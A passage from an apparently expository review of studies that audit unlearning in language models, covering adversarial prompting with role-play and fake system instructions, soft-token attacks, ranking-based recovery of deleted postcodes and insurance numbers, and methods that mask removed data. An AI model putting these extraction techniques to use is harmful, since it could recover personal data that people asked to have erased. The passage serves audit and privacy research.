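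The other four methods change the model's parameters. They are negative preference optimization (NPO), its simpler form SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which penalizes the true answer and rewards a plausible false one. The team attacked these methods on an unlearning request that covered two authors, with 20 questions about each.

A second language model wrote the attacking prompts in eight styles, including direct questions, role-play, appeals to authority, fake system instructions and unfinished text for the tested model to complete. When a prompt failed, the attacking model reworded it and tried again. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

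| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, all styles | Leaks, direct requests | Leaks, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

Before unlearning, the rate was 87.5%, so the four methods lowered it by only 3 to 15 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues describe this as a gap between ordinary questions and adversarial ones. But direct requests, which differ little from ordinary questions, worked about 80% of the time, so much of the gap may come from the measure. Forget quality compares the probabilities of prepared answers and does not measure the text the model writes. The test also uses only 40 questions, so it can detect a difference at the usual 5% level only if the share of questions below some truth ratio differs by about 30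 percentage points or more between the two models.

The four unlearned models also leaked different things. Across 320 combinations of question and style, the correlation between any two models' leakage scores was at most 0.29. A developer that switches to another unlearning method therefore can't reuse the list of weak spots found with the previous one.

### What the leakage threshold counts

The 0.2 threshold is low because even a partial answer can harm someone, but it also counts some wrong answers as leaks. One of the researchers read ten of the 1,280 responses without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. Of the other three, the judge had wrongly flagged two as leaks and missed one real leak.

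In one false alarm, the model called an author's father an architect and his mother a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored this response 0.739. It gave only 0.412 to a response that repeated the correct answer almost word for word. The real leak it missed scored 0.190, just below the threshold.

Across all the responses, the judge's scores correlated strongly (0.924) with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. This correlation is weaker support for the judge's scores than it looks, because word overlap can be misleading in the same way. The false sentence about the parents shares its structure and most of its words with the true one.

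Rewording failed prompts gives the judge more chances to count a wrong answer as a leak. If one in five wrong answers scored above 0.2 and attempts were independent, three wrong answers would produce at least one false leak about half the time.

Some correct answers are also poor evidence of memorization. The paper's main example of a leak is the SimNPO model's output that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anybody might guess from his surname. Other leaks are much stronger evidence. For example, the NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how the professions of another author's parents had shaped his writing, which would be very hard to guess.

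Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages, without adversarial wording. Only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks, but this test used a different rule, which required a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, so if the models replied in the language of the question, comparing their replies with an English answer would miss most correct ones. The rate was zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, none of which uses the Latin alphabet. The low overall rate is therefore weak evidence that translated questions don't cause leaks.

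### Tests strong enough to find anything

A more powerful attack can make an audit less reliable. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines a white-box attack that earlier researchers had used to recover unlearned text.

A model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft token is a list whose numbers the auditor can set freely, even to values that match no real word. The auditor appends a few soft tokens to a question and adjusts their numbers until the model outputs the answer. If the model needs more soft tokens after unlearning than before, the removal seems to have worked.

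The team tried this on TOFU with seven unlearning methods. On average, Llama 2 needed 2.95 soft tokens after training on the fictitious authors and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning them. A version never trained on them needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant. Results on Llama 3 were similar.

The numbers varied so much from question to question that the test could have missed a small difference. In a second, more conclusive experiment, the team forced the model to output strings of random characters, which almost certainly appear in no training data. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

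The auditor adjusts the soft tokens towards a known answer and so writes the answer into the prompt. A soft token for Llama 2 consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A string of 150 characters drawn from 94 possible ones contains about 983 bits, so one soft token has far more room than the string needs. A successful attack is therefore not evidence that the text was in the model.

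Ordinary prompts can also leak the answer to the model, as the two-letter fragments in LMP2 may have done. An auditor who has to use the true answer should use it to grade the response and keep it out of the prompt.

### A control model that never saw the data

An auditor can detect false alarms by running the same test on a control model, one trained in the same way but without the forget set. Suppose the test finds leaks at rate O in the original model, U in the unlearned model and C in the control. The control's leaks must come from guesses, inferences or errors by the judge, so the auditor subtracts them:

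share of the original leakage that remains = (U − C) / (O − C)

For SimNPO in the Microsoft study, O is 87.5% and U is 74.7%. If the control's rate were 10%, the share would be 64.7/77.5, or 83%, and unlearning would have achieved very little. If it were 60%, the share would be 14.7/27.5, or 53%. The word-for-word answers make a rate as high as 60% unlikely, but only a test could establish the control's actual rate. Gupta and colleagues needed a control model to calculate forget quality but report no attack on it.

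The control, a model retrained without the removed data, needs the same prompts, number of attempts and judge as the unlearned model. It should also keep related knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can infer a removed fact from related facts it still holds, even when the removed fact seems to be gone and the model has low confidence in the related ones. A model retrained without a woman's employer might still infer it from her job title and home town. The control would show that the answer is an inference, but the answer would still disclose her employer.

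Nobody will train a full control version of a commercial model just to answer one request. An auditor could instead ask the same questions about invented people with similar names, or test an older version of the model trained before the data appeared. These are only substitutes, but either would have shown how often a model gives Kuwait as the location of someone named Al-Kuwaiti.

### Answers hidden at the bottom of the ranking

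Some audits look for a removed detail in the model's output probabilities. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They trained two open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, until the models could repeat every detail, then tried five methods of removing some of the details.

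Three of the methods were versions of gradient ascent, which makes the true answer less probable. Suppose the next character of a postcode is 5. After gradient ascent, the model might give every other digit a probability of about 0.00001 and 5 only 0.000000001, while nearly all the probability goes to nonsense. The model never writes the postcode, but 5 stands out as the least likely digit, which would not be expected in a model that was not trained on the postcode.

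Hu and colleagues allowed only letters or digits, as the postcode format requires, and picked the least likely one at each position. This recovered about 97% of the postcodes from DeepSeek-7B, which had scored 100% for forgetting them after one version of gradient ascent.

The auditor in this experiment knows the question and the format of the answer, but not the answer itself, so nothing like the soft token problem can occur. Hu and colleagues also tested a control model trained without the forget set. Picking that model's least likely characters did not change its scores for postcodes and insurance numbers, and changed its other scores only slightly.

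The fourth method, preference optimization, trained the model to reply "I don't know". With this method, the true answer had stayed among the model's most likely answers. When Hu and colleagues allowed only valid years and picked the most likely one, the forgetting score for years of birth fell from 82% to 3%. For blood types, it fell from 85% to 10%.

NPO resisted extraction better. Picking the most likely valid characters recovered little more than ordinary questions did, but a search that kept many candidate postcodes at once still came closer to the true postcodes than the same number of random guesses.

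The postcode tests covered only five people, with four wordings of each question, and the models had learned the details by fine-tuning shortly before. Still, the results give developers a reason to stop unlearning once a detail is about as probable as it would be in the control. CodeEraser, for example, pushed memorization of secrets far below the level for unseen code, which might make the secrets stand out. An auditor who uses WikiMem after a removal should check whether the true value still ranks first and whether it now ranks unusually low.

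### Looking at the internal representations

Auditors can also examine a model's activations. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compare the activations of the old and new models for the same texts. They train a simple classifier on each model's last layer to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set.

They measure success in bits. If half the texts come from the forget set, a classifier that is always right provides one bit per text, and one that guesses at random provides none. To find out what the models have in common, they require the two classifiers to make the same predictions. The information that the classifiers can still provide under this restriction is residual knowledge. Whatever only the old model provides is unlearned knowledge:

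information in the old model = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

If the old model provides 0.9 bits and the two models share 0.4, the method has removed 0.5 bits. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
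| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The control scored almost zero, which shows that the classifiers don't simply recognise the topic or style of the forget set. Residual knowledge also predicted the success of later fine-tuning attacks better than membership inference did, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.41 respectively for the Llama models.

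The exact values call for caution, however. The old model is the same for every method, so unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total for each. In the table, the total is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent but 0.89 for RMU.

The measure also concerns only whether a text belonged to the forget set, not what the text contains. A model could lose an author's birthplace and still process questions about that author differently from other questions, perhaps because of the unlearning itself. The classifiers have to agree on which texts belong to the forget set, but they can agree for different reasons, so the measure could count this difference in processing as residual knowledge.

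RMU performed best here, but it had the highest leakage rate in the Microsoft study. The two studies used different models and settings. Some of RMU's leaks in the Microsoft study may also be false alarms. In one, the model described a novelist as an expert in computer programming, and the judge's score of 0.213 was just high enough to count as a leak. Still, developers could choose different methods depending on which study they relied on.

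Chen, Zhang and colleagues found similar disagreements between audits. They asked Llama 3 8B about celebrities after trying to remove its knowledge of 30 of them, and measured how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. The overlap was 0.794 before unlearning. Refusal training reduced it to 0.456, but instructing the model to play an obedient assistant raised it to 0.805. Gradient ascent reduced it to 0.274, and the same instruction lowered it further to 0.157.

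Their own method worked better on the gradient ascent model. It adds noise to the person's name, records how the activations change, and adds that change to the activations while the model answers. This raised the overlap to 0.538. But after NPO, the unlearned model scored 0.869 on plain questions, higher than before unlearning, so higher overlap doesn't always mean more knowledge.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting and that inspecting a model's representations directly is still an open problem. For now, a re-audit needs several tests, each with a control.

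### Evidence for the person who asked

All these tests help the developer, but the person who asked for the removal also wants some evidence that it happened. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, try to provide it by comparing the model before and after. For an answer of n tokens, they calculate the average log-probability gap:

gap = (1/n) × sum over the tokens of [ln P_old(token) − ln P_new(token)]

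The gap is the average rise in negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token of the answer. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 in the old model and 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05 in the new one. Their NLLs rise by 4.50, 1.39 and 2.89, so the gap is 2.93. An answer that the developer wanted to keep should have a gap close to zero.

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU. They measured auditability by the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retain-set answer. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 20 authors to forget, eight methods scored at least 0.988, while gradient ascent scored 0.543, CEU 0.695 and SatImp 0.755.

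The researchers added a training stage called GapWiden for those three methods. It penalizes any forget-set answer whose gap is below 6 and keeps the gap for retained answers near zero. A gap of 6 means each token is about 400 times less probable on average (geometric mean). After this stage, all three scored 1.000.

A perfect score is less impressive when training directly optimizes the quantity the audit measures. Tiwary and colleagues also choose the best of four statistics for each method, using the same data they report results on. A fairer test would fix the statistic in advance and use new wordings of the removed facts.

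A large gap shows that the new model gives an answer a lower probability than the old one did. Hu and colleagues recovered postcodes because unlearning had made them so improbable. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained the parameters of either model might similarly use the gap to extract the deleted data, and they warn against using GapWiden on models whose parameters are public.

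The requester also has to trust the provider's evidence, because only the provider holds both models. She cannot calculate the gap herself or check which model answers her questions. The researchers note that even retraining from scratch cannot demonstrate deletion to an outsider. The gap also does not cover facts missing from the forget set or other people's details that surface after the removal.

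### Masking is not erasure

GapWiden creates a new problem, because a model that behaves strangely when asked about a certain person reveals that she requested a removal. The CNIL objects to blacklists because of the same risk. Tiwary and colleagues therefore add a second stage, GapVeil, which hides the difference from users.

GapVeil takes its answers from the original model and uses the unlearned model only as a detector. The original model drafts a reply, and both models score it. The user receives the draft unless the gap between their scores is above a threshold. In that case, GapVeil rejects the draft, blocks its content words and has the original model try again, up to three times. If every draft fails, the user receives the one with the smallest gap.

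GapVeil made removal requests harder to detect. Across the unlearning methods, an attacker's advantage over guessing had ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, on a scale where 0.5 is perfect detection. With GapVeil, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.15. On TOFU, GapVeil also kept more of the knowledge about other authors than most unlearned models did, which isn't surprising, since the original model writes the answers. On news articles, where the forget and retain sets overlap more, the average retained-knowledge score fell from 0.569 to 0.380 because GapVeil also rejected harmless drafts.

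The paper's sample answers show two further problems. The original model said that one author's books served as key resources in academic courses. GapVeil blocked that wording, but the next draft said that her works were "widely used as textbook materials", which reveals much the same fact. The paper's forgetting score counts content words from the correct answer, so it can miss a leak like this. In another case, the original model correctly described a geologist as a member of a university faculty, and the replacement answer denied that she held such a position. If she were a real person, GapVeil would have introduced a false statement about her.

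Hu and colleagues argue that changing only the prompt or how a model picks its words does not truly remove information, because the original model is preserved. By this standard, GapVeil only hides information. Tiwary and colleagues criticise other methods that leave the original model intact, because these produce no unlearned parameters for a provider to audit. Their own system does produce such parameters, but the evidence of deletion applies to a model that doesn't write the answers.

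Masking is still useful when outsiders can reach a model only through a chat service, because a mask that works keeps them from seeing the data. The CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate. But an employee or a thief with the original parameters could switch GapVeil off and query the model again. A provider that uses GapVeil can truthfully tell a requester that it tries to block her data, but not that it has erased the data.

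Goel and colleagues propose an abstention rule that refuses a question when the classifiers for the old and new models both link it to the forget set. With RMU, this raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. The rule has the same weakness, though, because the provider has to keep the old model to run it.

To erase the data, a provider would have to deploy the unlearned model and delete the original. It could not recalculate the gap after that, so it would need to save the results first. An outside auditor could test the original, unlearned and control models, record which version is deployed, and witness the deletion of the original. Chen, Xu and colleagues likewise suggest that auditors may have to rely on verified procedures, because tests of the finished model may never settle whether the data was erased. The requester would still have to trust the auditor's word that no other copy of the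 original model exists.
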